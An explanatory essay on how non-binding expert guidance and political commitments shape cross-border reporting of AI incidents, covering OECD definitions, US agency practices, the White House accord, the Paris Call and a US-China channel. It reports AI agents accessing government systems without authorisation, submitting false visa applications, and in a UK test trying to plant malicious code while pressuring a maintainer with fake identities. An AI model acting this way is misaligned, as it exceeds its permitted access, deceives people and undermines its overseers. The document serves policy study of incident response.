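# Non-binding expert guidance and cooperation between states on AI incidents

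## What an AI incident report is and why it may need to cross a border

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm in one country, the people who know most about what went wrong may work for a company in another. Most international guidance on what they should report, and to whom, comes from expert bodies that cannot punish anyone who ignores it. It is an open question whether such guidance can keep states and AI companies cooperating, especially when one of them would benefit from keeping quiet. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) belonging to the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health portal. According to the same article, the government's own systems missed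 the breach, and the government heard of it only on 10 September.

In an incident report, someone who knows about an AI incident gives the facts to someone who may have to act on them. An agent with internet access can reach a server in almost any country, so the developer and the victim are often in different countries. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also points out that a developer, a foreign evaluator, a cloud provider and a customer can all share one system. A fault that one of them finds may therefore matter to the rest.

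### What counts as an incident

For the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew the line at actual harm. An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

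- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, therefore counts as a hazard rather than an incident. Perset and Aranda also define a serious incident, such as one that kills someone, and an AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. They let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means.

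In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "incident" more broadly to mean events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses.

Neither definition depends on who initiated the harmful act. Three US agencies used that test in a list of voluntary practices of 16 October 2026. They are the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the intelligence service NSA (National Security Agency) and the cyber-defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). Their term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits on its task or the controls that let people oversee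 it. "Uninstructed" excludes anything the operator ordered or an attacker brought about, for instance by hiding commands in a text that the agent reads. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, though the two overlap when an agent breaks into someone else's machine. A control incident does not have to cause harm, so an agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused one even if the money is returned the next day. The agencies use a separate term, "control near-miss", for an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

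A British test gives an idea of how much depends on the choice. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, with the open internet available and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, Eurasia Review reports, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world, 19 actions in all. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. (The figures are no guide to how often commercial products fail, since the testers had loosened the controls on purpose.)

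Under the OECD's definitions, the attempt on the software project was a hazard, and, based on the investigators' findings, the whole exercise produced no incidents. Under Wei and Heim's wording, the attempt was an incident because the code could have done damage. It was almost certainly a control incident in the American sense too, regardless of the maintainer's refusal. The only arguable point there is whether the milder of the 19 actions were "significant". A government that asked developers to report only incidents in the OECD's sense would never have heard about any of this, and neither would other governments whose agencies ran the same model.

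There is still a good case for collecting near misses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has observed that as nuclear plants become safer, reportable incidents become too few to support statistical conclusions, while records of minor events and near misses still show which safety barriers are weak. But a wide definition can produce more false alarms. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that false alarms erode a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. At a summit in New Delhi, Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, called for standardised definitions and thought that flexible ones could serve several regulatory regimes at once (Business Standard, 2026).

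### How a report travels

Information about an incident starts with the developer, the company or institute that trains or tests the model. The developer holds the logs of what the agent did, any reasoning the agent wrote down, and the model itself, and may well be the only one that knows anything has happened. Under the October practices, developers should monitor the model, the software around it and the network, and should set "canaries", which are tripwires for detecting agents that have left their intended bounds. An engineer who raises the alarm may delay the company's work, because the same practices call for shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Delay is expensive in an industry where, as Mengesha puts it, private returns favour speed.

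Next the company has to work out what happened and whether it is the kind of event that anyone outside should hear about. The agent's own account of its conduct is poor evidence, however fluent, so investigators need tool logs and network records. The October practices add that people should verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. This takes time, and NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides on the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is still checking or is stalling. OpenAI attributed its own gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.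 Managers also lose some flexibility once they classify an event. Mengesha argues that companies resist fixed triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

The developer then notifies its own government. In the United States, a company should first make whatever reports the law requires, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA, and may then volunteer details of the agent's behaviour to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. In doing so, it gives up control over how the incident is described, risks an investigation or new rules, and has to trust officials with commercial secrets. The Frontier Model Forum slides also caution against designing informal exchanges in ways that accidentally trigger formal reporting obligations, which would presumably make companies share less.

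From this point a government also knows the facts, and it has its own interests. It may want to repair its networks before the incident becomes public, or to keep rivals from learning what its companies' models can do. Telling the affected state also means admitting that a company under its jurisdiction has caused trouble abroad. The developer can notify the victim directly, and the October practices recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties whose systems it used only to reach the final target. But such a notice can serve as evidence against its sender. The task force that Australia set up after hearing from OpenAI is considering, among other things, whether anyone committed a criminal offence. The affected state has the most to gain from an early warning but is the worst placed to ask for one, because it may not know that an incident has occurred.

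Once both sides know about the incident, the developer can reconstruct what the agent tried, and the owner of the damaged system can tell what the agent reached and how valuable it was. They have to exchange records to get a full account, but doing so exposes how the developer builds and monitors its models and where the owner's network is weak. They may have little time to negotiate terms. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

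The last step is to publish the lessons so that developers and operators elsewhere can check their own systems. Publication may reduce customers' confidence in the developer, and too much detail would show attackers how to cause similar incidents. Eurasia Review proposes combining confidential technical reports for regulators and affected operators with public summaries. Many events never reach this step. The OECD's public monitor started from press coverage because, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, companies and others leave many incidents undisclosed. Incidents that do become public may still offer limited lessons. Marko Grobelnik, who co-chaired the OECD's expert group on incidents, said at the New Delhi summit that current monitoring does not show what caused an incident.

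### Reporting and response

Reporting an incident means passing on facts about it, while response means acting on those facts by containing the system, patching the vulnerability it used, and warning others who have the same vulnerability. The Frontier Model Forum slides distinguish the two by timing and direction. A report goes one way, typically from a company to an authority, within a set period after the event. Response begins as soon as someone identifies the incident, and information has to flow back and forth among the developer's staff and the affected parties. The slides list a third activity, information sharing, which is the continuing exchange of knowledge about weaknesses and threats, whether or not an incident has occurred.

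Guidance may do well at one of these and badly at another. A common form for reports is fairly easy to agree on, but a company can fill it in perfectly a month after the damage. A developer and a hospital might repair a breach together within hours but tell nobody, so other hospitals learn nothing from it. The slides warn against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the capacity to respond. Expert bodies differ in how much they cover. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) expressly leaves out preventive and corrective action, while the American practices cover shutdown, recovery and reporting. Mengesha thinks that companies' safety policies neglect response in particular. The policies set out what would make a company withhold a model, but offer little on how it would work with governments and infrastructure operators after a failure.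 He expects that some of the critical conversations would take place for the first time during a crisis.

### Duties, promises and advice

A binding duty is one that the law imposes. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, states must notify the World Health Organization of certain dangerous disease outbreaks within a fixed time. A state that fails to do so breaks a treaty, though it may face no penalty, since many binding rules have none. A political commitment is a public promise without legal force. If ministers sign a declaration that they will warn one another about AI incidents, a government that breaks it can expect criticism but not a lawsuit. Expert advice consists of definitions, forms and recommended steps that states and companies may lawfully ignore. It contains no promise, and its authority rests on its authors' knowledge of the subject.

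In practice, the categories overlap. The October practices are voluntary, and the agencies state that they are not legal guidance, yet National Law Review predicts they will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. A legislature can also make an expert definition binding by copying it into a statute.

When no party can compel another, cooperation depends on what the parties expect of one another. Reciprocity means cooperating only as long as the other side does. For example, one state warns another about a rogue agent and expects a similar warning later. Defection means breaking the shared practice for one's own gain, here mostly by hiding an incident, delaying the report or playing it down. Reputation is what others expect of a party based on its past conduct. It has a wider reach than reciprocity because a government that has never dealt with a developer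 can still look at how the developer has treated others and decide whether to buy from it.

But whoever reports an incident bears most of the burden, while the benefit spreads to everyone who can avoid the same failure, so each party is tempted to learn from others' reports and file none of its own. Mengesha describes preparedness for AI failures as a public good with this weakness, and argues that fully solving the problem would take institutions strong enough to verify commitments and enforce reciprocity. Without them, he would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the status quo. He also cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which players decide how much to invest together in averting a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the danger point lay, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. If that carries over to AI, an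 agreed definition of a serious incident might be more useful than its lack of legal force suggests, because each party would at least know when to expect the others to act.

Views differ on how much expert guidance can achieve. One view is that guidance is enough, because states and developers that share definitions, forms and contacts will find it in their interest to use them. Another is that it brings only shallow cooperation, in which parties follow the advice as long as it asks for little more than they would do anyway. A third is that guidance works when courts, regulators, insurers or customers enforce it, because they can impose penalties that an expert body cannot.

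## Who gives guidance on AI incidents and what has been promised

AI has no counterpart to the International Health Regulations. As of December 2026, the OECD, the United Nations and three US agencies have given expert advice to developers and governments. That autumn, companies made promises in Washington, companies and governments did so in Paris, and the American and Chinese presidents made promises to each other.

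| Arrangement | Who issued it | Who should act on it | What it asks after an incident | If they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reporting framework, 2025 | OECD | Governments and others that record incidents | Describe the event under 29 criteria | Nothing |
| Scientific panel on AI, 2025 | UN General Assembly | UN member states | Nothing (the panel assesses research) | Nothing |
| Key practices, October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or test AI agents | Notify victims, government and, where appropriate, the public | No penalty, though courts may take note |
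| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | The six companies | Find and fix the problem | No legal consequence |
| Task force statement, October 2026 | White House | All AI companies | Disclose at once and repair the harm | No stated penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | The signatories | Share alerts about serious incidents | No stated penalty |
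| US-China channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Each other | Unpublished | Unpublished |

### Expert advice

The OECD's common reporting framework, which Perset and colleagues published in 2025, is in effect a form with 29 criteria. They cover basic facts such as the date and a description of the event, the kind of harm and its severity, the people affected, and the system itself, including its data, model and task. Some criteria are mandatory for a complete report and the rest are optional, but nobody has to file a report, and the framework sets no deadline for those who do.

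The OECD wrote its framework for governments that are building their own reporting schemes, and they can add questions to it. The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on serious incidents to align with the framework. If Canada and Japan collect the same core facts, an analyst can pool their records and spot a failure that was too rare in either country to stand out. The framework would help much less during an incident. A hospital trying to lock out an AI agent needs network addresses and the names of compromised accounts, but most of the 29 criteria are more useful for statistical analysis.

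The United Nations has an expert panel on AI but no scheme for AI incidents. The General Assembly created the panel, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may come from the same country. They assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field, and write a yearly summary report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They present the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments and others. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

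The panel has no mandate to receive incident reports, investigate them or issue warnings, and a yearly report would be too infrequent for timely warnings. It could help indirectly by giving governments a shared account of which failures are dangerous. But the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so the panel's findings may have little influence on the US government.

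The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October give the fullest advice on incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA aimed them at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased agents running with reduced safeguards. The British test of July 2026 would fit that description well. A hospital that only uses a finished product is only marginally part of the intended audience.

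Three of the ten practices concern reporting. According to National Law Review, a developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts of what the agent did, and share lessons with the firms that provide the developer's testing and infrastructure. Its voluntary reports to the specialist centres at NIST and the NSA should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, which an ordinary cybersecurity report could leave out. The developer should also give the public details as early as feasible, where disclosure is appropriate.

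Some of the other practices may matter just as much to a foreign government. Developers should keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its intermediate versions and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter, including logs of actions that the controls blocked. They should also set up channels for outsiders to report problems and write an after-action report. A victim abroad who notices something odd would then have someone to contact, and an investigator who arrives months later would still have evidence to examine.

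None of the ten practices deals with foreign governments as such. A developer should tell a foreign agency if an agent got into the agency's systems, as happened with Australia's health portal, but only because the agency is a victim. A neighbouring country's health ministry, which may run the same software, has to wait for a public account or hope that the US government passes on the news.

Ignoring the practices breaks no law. But National Law Review expects the agencies' definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that companies must hand over in lawsuits. Congress is also considering a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

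An executive of the security company Mitiga argued in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect the people whom agents harm. By the executive's account, about half of the incidents that four American developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so the advice was not written for them. Mitiga sells security services and has an interest in finding gaps, but this gap is real. Under the practices, a developer should warn an affected hospital, for example, but they contain no guidance on what the hospital should do with the warning.

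The same article objects that the definition of a control incident leaves out hijacked agents. Ordinary cybersecurity reporting would catch many of these cases. Timing is a harder problem, because under the American scheme a developer needs to know the cause of an incident to decide whether it was a control incident, and investigators often establish the cause last.

MeriTalk reported that NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, possibly in two parts. One would deal with cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, the other with misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The second part could cover products already on the market, which the October practices mostly leave out. NIST also wants to bring organisations together to exchange lessons, and to examine what AI incident reports need to contain.

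### The White House accord and the task force

In early September 2026 the White House had a plan for overseeing advanced models, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it included no process for companies to publicly disclose harm that a model did before its release. A breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had exposed this gap. The few companies involved were largely relying on memory, and the White House meant to keep the plan confidential, which would make it hard for other governments to build on.

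The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

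The accord is one page long and describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

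None of the four layers, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, requires a company to tell a government, a victim or another developer about an incident, so bad news can stop at the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord specifies no common auditor or single testing method. Clean audits at two companies may therefore mean quite different things.

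Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories left open the possibility of lawmakers later turning its measures into law, and they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could produce a rule on notification, but the signatories have not promised one.

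The administration took a harder line ten days later. Anthropic had just told the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, that the company's models had used government and other systems without authorisation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the task force's response in full. The task force said that companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and that this was "not optional". The demand applies to every AI company, including those that never signed the accord. The officials also told Anthropic that they expected it to be fully transparent with the affected parties and the public.

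This probably does not amount to a legal duty. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear what penalties or means of enforcement would apply. The officials referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but if they meant the accord, it has no clause on notification. The officials also did not define an incident, and "incidents involving their models" could literally include every case in which a user talks a chatbot into breaking its rules. A week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA described sharing control incidents with the government as voluntary. A cautious company could satisfy both statements by notifying the government at once and volunteering the technical details later, but it would be guessing at what officials want.

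The task force has some leverage. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is Director of National Intelligence. His co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a senior official at the Pentagon, a large buyer of AI. The task force may also clear up some confusion about what to report. At its first meeting, it planned protocols for developers to warn the government in advance and systematically report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), according to UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*. The members did not discuss new laws.

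On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and set dates for carrying out the accord, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These dates make the accord more concrete, and better monitoring should bring more incidents to light, but a company could meet every deadline without telling anyone outside the company about its next incident.

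### The Paris Call

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory that learns of an incident can therefore take weeks to alert the others without clearly breaking its promise.

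The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Call, while Google and Meta are bound, at least morally, only by the accord, and Microsoft only by the Call. If one of Google's agents broke into a French hospital's network, France could not point to any promise by Google to send an alert, and would have to rely on the American practices or the task force's demand for transparency. If the incident happened at OpenAI, France could point to the company's promise, but the US government has made no similar promise.

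### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, absent from the Paris Call, had made their own arrangement during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each side announced it in a few lines. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel, but called the technology AI throughout and the events "AI-related incidents".

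The difference in terms probably means little. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says that the two leaders had agreed to use the American term. But the wording could matter in a later dispute, because neither text contains a definition that would settle it. An official in Beijing might count a criminal's use of a chatbot to plan a cyberattack as "AI-related", while an official in Washington might reserve "SI incidents" for failures of the system itself.

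In New York before the summit, US and Chinese economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Both texts leave this out, and the published commitment is to establish a channel. Neither government has publicly promised to warn the other, so either could stay silent about an incident without breaking the September agreement as published.

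The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. These points concern how the two countries should use AI and would not help an official decide when to use the channel.

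InfoCom said the channel was meant to help de-escalate serious incidents. It noted that, as of late September, the White House had given no starting date, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. The governments have still not published which incidents would trigger its use, who staffs it, how quickly a party must call or answer, or how the recipient must protect what it learns.

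Suppose an agent that an American company is testing gets into the network of a Chinese port one night, and the company shuts it down an hour later without any damage. In American terms this is a control incident, but an American official who thinks of incidents as events that cause harm might see no reason to call Chinese counterparts. Chinese investigators who find the intrusion might suspect an American cyberattack. A call would be most useful before they reach that conclusion, which could be the next morning. Without an agreed trigger and deadline for calling, the official has to decide alone whether to volunteer an embarrassing fact to a rival.

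Who makes the call affects whether the other side believes it. In Washington, the NSA's specialist centre might know most about the agent, but because the NSA is also an intelligence service, Chinese officials would have reason to wonder whether it had other motives for calling. A diplomat might seem less threatening but be less able to answer technical questions. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If the port served the navy, the official would have to know which line to use.

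The lack of published rules on protecting shared information may be harder to overcome. To show that the intrusion was an accident, the American side might have to explain how the agent escaped its test environment and which software flaw it used. The port could then repair its systems, but Chinese intelligence could use the same flaw elsewhere before other operators had fixed it. The company also worries that anything it tells its own government might reach foreign competitors. A rule limiting who may see a report, and for what purpose, would ease both concerns, although each side would find it hard to check that the other was obeying it.

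Even through a well-designed channel, neither government can pass on what its companies do not tell it. Curi and colleagues report that Anthropic discovered the misuse of government systems in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October about false visa applications that one of its models had submitted in May and August. If the applications had gone to a Chinese consulate instead, Washington could not have used the channel to explain them until Anthropic reported them. In the United States, such reports depend on voluntary practices and a demand with no stated penalty. The September announcements do not show how Chinese developers would inform Beijing.

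The argument does not hold in every case. A government may run the test itself, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July, or its intelligence agencies may find out on their own. The victim may notice first and ask. The accord's external auditors could become another source, but they report to the company's board and have no duty to inform officials. Companies also publish some incidents, and Beijing can read those reports without a channel. The channel would then be most useful in the days or weeks before publication, and for facts too sensitive to publish.

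In these cases, a government depends most on early and candid reports from its own companies. Until it gets them reliably, the other side cannot tell whether its silence on the channel means that there has been no incident, that the government is hiding one, or that a company has hidden one from the government.

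## The view that expert guidance is enough

Supporters of expert guidance think that when a government fails to report an AI incident, the reason is usually innocent. Its officials may be unsure whether the event counts, what the other side needs to know, or whom to call. On this view, states and developers generally want to hear about dangerous failures, because a weakness in one company's agent may well exist in another's. They lack a shared definition, a common form and a contact point, and an expert body can supply all three without any power to punish. Few writers state the view this strongly, but Mengesha comes close when he suggests that transparency, rather than legal commitment, may be enough to improve coordination substantially.

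### Choosing the same form

Suppose two states each have to choose a form for AI incident reports. Form A sorts incidents by the harm they caused and form B by what the agent did. Either would do, but the states can use each other's reports only if they choose the same one. Say that a working exchange is worth 2 to each state and a failed one is worth nothing:

| | State 2 uses form A | State 2 uses form B |
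|---|---|---|
| **State 1 uses form A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **State 1 uses form B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is State 1's gain and the second is State 2's. Game theorists call this a coordination game. If both states use A, or both use B, neither gains by switching alone. The difficulty is reaching one of these outcomes. If State 1 thinks State 2 will choose A with probability *p*, then A is worth 2*p* to it on average and B is worth 2(1 − *p*), so it should choose A when *p* is above one half. Without any information about what State 2 will choose, *p* may be close to one half, and the states could easily end up with different forms.

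Suppose a body both states trust recommends form A. The numbers in the table stay the same, and nobody will punish a state for using B. But State 1 expects State 2 to have read the recommendation, and to expect State 1 to have read it too. That pushes *p* above one half, so A becomes the better choice for State 1, and State 2 reasons the same way. The recommendation makes A a focal point, an option that each side picks because it expects the other to pick it, even if A isn't the better form.

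Coordination is harder if the states prefer different forms. If State 2 has already built its software around form B, matching on B might be worth 3 to it and matching on A only 2. It will then choose A only if it thinks the probability that State 1 will choose A is above three fifths, so the recommending body needs more influence. But once both states expect A, State 2 still has no reason to choose B.

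Guzman and Meyer (2010) write in *International Soft Law* that coordination is the simplest reason for states to use soft law, roughly non-binding rules and promises that still shape what states expect of each other. In their example, several countries may want to host the Olympic Games, but once the International Olympic Committee has chosen a city, the losers do not stage rival Games. Non-binding memoranda between national competition regulators, which mostly deal with sharing information, are a closer parallel to incident reporting. Officials who know the subject can sign them without the clearance that a binding agreement needs. Regulators also have little reason to break them, though Guzman and Meyer add that virtually all the meaningful commitments in them are discretionary.

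Some of what has happened in AI fits this picture. The European Commission wants to align its guidance with the OECD's framework although nothing obliges it to, and a trusted body could probably fix the mismatch between the American and Chinese terms for incidents. Mengesha cites the IAEA's standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, which lets people in different organisations interpret an event without renegotiating terms in the middle of a crisis. He would go further and have developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file "if-then" plans in a public authority's registry, so that each could see how the others meant to respond. (He would also consider bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to act, which is more than guidance.)

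### Why willing states fail to report

States often miss reporting deadlines even when a treaty binds them, which seems to count against the view that they want to report. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) starts from the assumption that states tend to keep their agreements, which Chayes and Chayes thought could be neither proved nor disproved. The paper argues that deliberate violations are rare and that most lapses come from unclear rules, weak capacity or delay.

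Unclear rules leave room for honest disagreement. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was arguable whether that counted as the periphery. The word "significant" in the American definition of a control incident could cause similar disagreement.

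Their evidence on capacity comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. Four years after its signing, only about half the member states had fully reported their annual consumption of certain ozone-destroying chemicals, as the agreement required. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. Threats do little good when a ministry has no staff able to complete the report, and the same would be true of a government with no staff able to read an AI agent's logs.

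New rules take years to change what people do. The ozone agreements began in 1985 with a convention that required states only to cooperate on research, information and policy. Two years later, states agreed to halve their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and by June 1990 they had agreed to end it. A supporter of guidance can argue that the OECD's framework, published in 2025, deserves similar patience.

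If these are the main obstacles for AI too, then an expert body is well placed to remove them with clearer definitions, templates and training. But Chayes and Chayes were writing about treaties, and part of their argument was that states feel obliged to obey the law, which does not apply to non-binding advice. They also described states' record on reporting duties as generally disappointing, and blamed weak capacity as well as low domestic priority, which templates will not change.

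Some apparent misunderstandings are deliberate. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers exploited vague federal rules that required them to hand over safety documents, by denying that defects existed and answering questions in misleading language. Some state laws also exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Better drafting helped, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but these rules were binding, and the companies had been trying to avoid them.

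### What soft law and experts can add

Supporters also argue that binding rules would be worse. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal judge how hard or soft a rule is by how binding it is, how precise it is, and how far a third party can interpret and apply it. A rule can therefore be soft in one respect and hard in another. The OECD's form, for instance, is quite precise, although nobody has to use it. Abbott and Snidal argue that softer arrangements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, help parties with different aims to compromise, and leave room to learn when the facts are uncertain. Room to learn matters a lot in AI, where a treaty's definitions could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

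Guzman and Meyer add that a state may accept more demanding terms if they are not binding. Washington politics is another reason to prefer non-binding guidance. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels between the two countries but warns against moving towards enforceable limits on AI. For people who share that position, the realistic choice is between a voluntary scheme and none.

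Experts may also change what governments want. The political scientist Peter Haas wrote about "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share an understanding of what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. Officials facing a technical problem turn to them for advice, and if members of one network advise several governments, those governments' policies tend to converge. For example, states moved to cut ozone-depleting chemicals as scientists came to agree on the damage. But those states then bound themselves by treaty, so the case is better evidence that experts have influence than that their advice is enough.

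A thin network of this kind exists for AI. Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing brought American and Chinese specialists together for unofficial talks over five years, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, thinks that the main obstacles to cooperation are now more political than technical. Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and Xiao wants them to be able to talk without fearing for their future travel or their institutions.

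### Reporting without blame

A form and a contact point help little if people are afraid to use them, so supporters usually want reporting to be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, as it is in parts of American industry. In 2025, Wei and Heim examined nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used the literature on incident reporting to identify seven dimensions on which schemes differ, then classified schemes from each industry. The table gives these dimensions, with aviation's confidential scheme as an example.

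| Dimension | Options | Aviation's confidential scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Aviation workers to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss, harm | Hazards as well as incidents |
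| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Protected |
| What happens next | Sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing of safety lessons |

Wei and Heim find that learning from incidents and holding people accountable for them are conflicting goals. If voluntary reports go straight to a regulator that can fine the sender, few people will send them. Few schemes try to serve both goals, and Wei and Heim suggest running a separate scheme for each. Near misses suit a voluntary scheme because they are plentiful and nobody has been hurt. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Fear is a common reason people don't report, and legal protection seems to reduce it. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report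 if courts could not obtain the reports.

However, these industries generally rely on legal duties for reports of deaths and serious injuries. One analysis found that manufacturers acting under such duties filed 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database. Wei and Heim also chose industries where reporting was already well established, so their study is a better guide to what mature schemes look like than to how often new ones succeed. The study supports using voluntary reporting to collect near misses and minor failures, alongside mandatory reporting of the worst harms.

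Aviation's scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has run since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, chose the space agency NASA to run it. NASA has no power over airlines. A worker who has made or seen a mistake sends a report to NASA. NASA removes details that would identify the sender, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, may not use the report to take action against anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. The scheme has received more than two million reports, which have provided information that was not available from other sources.

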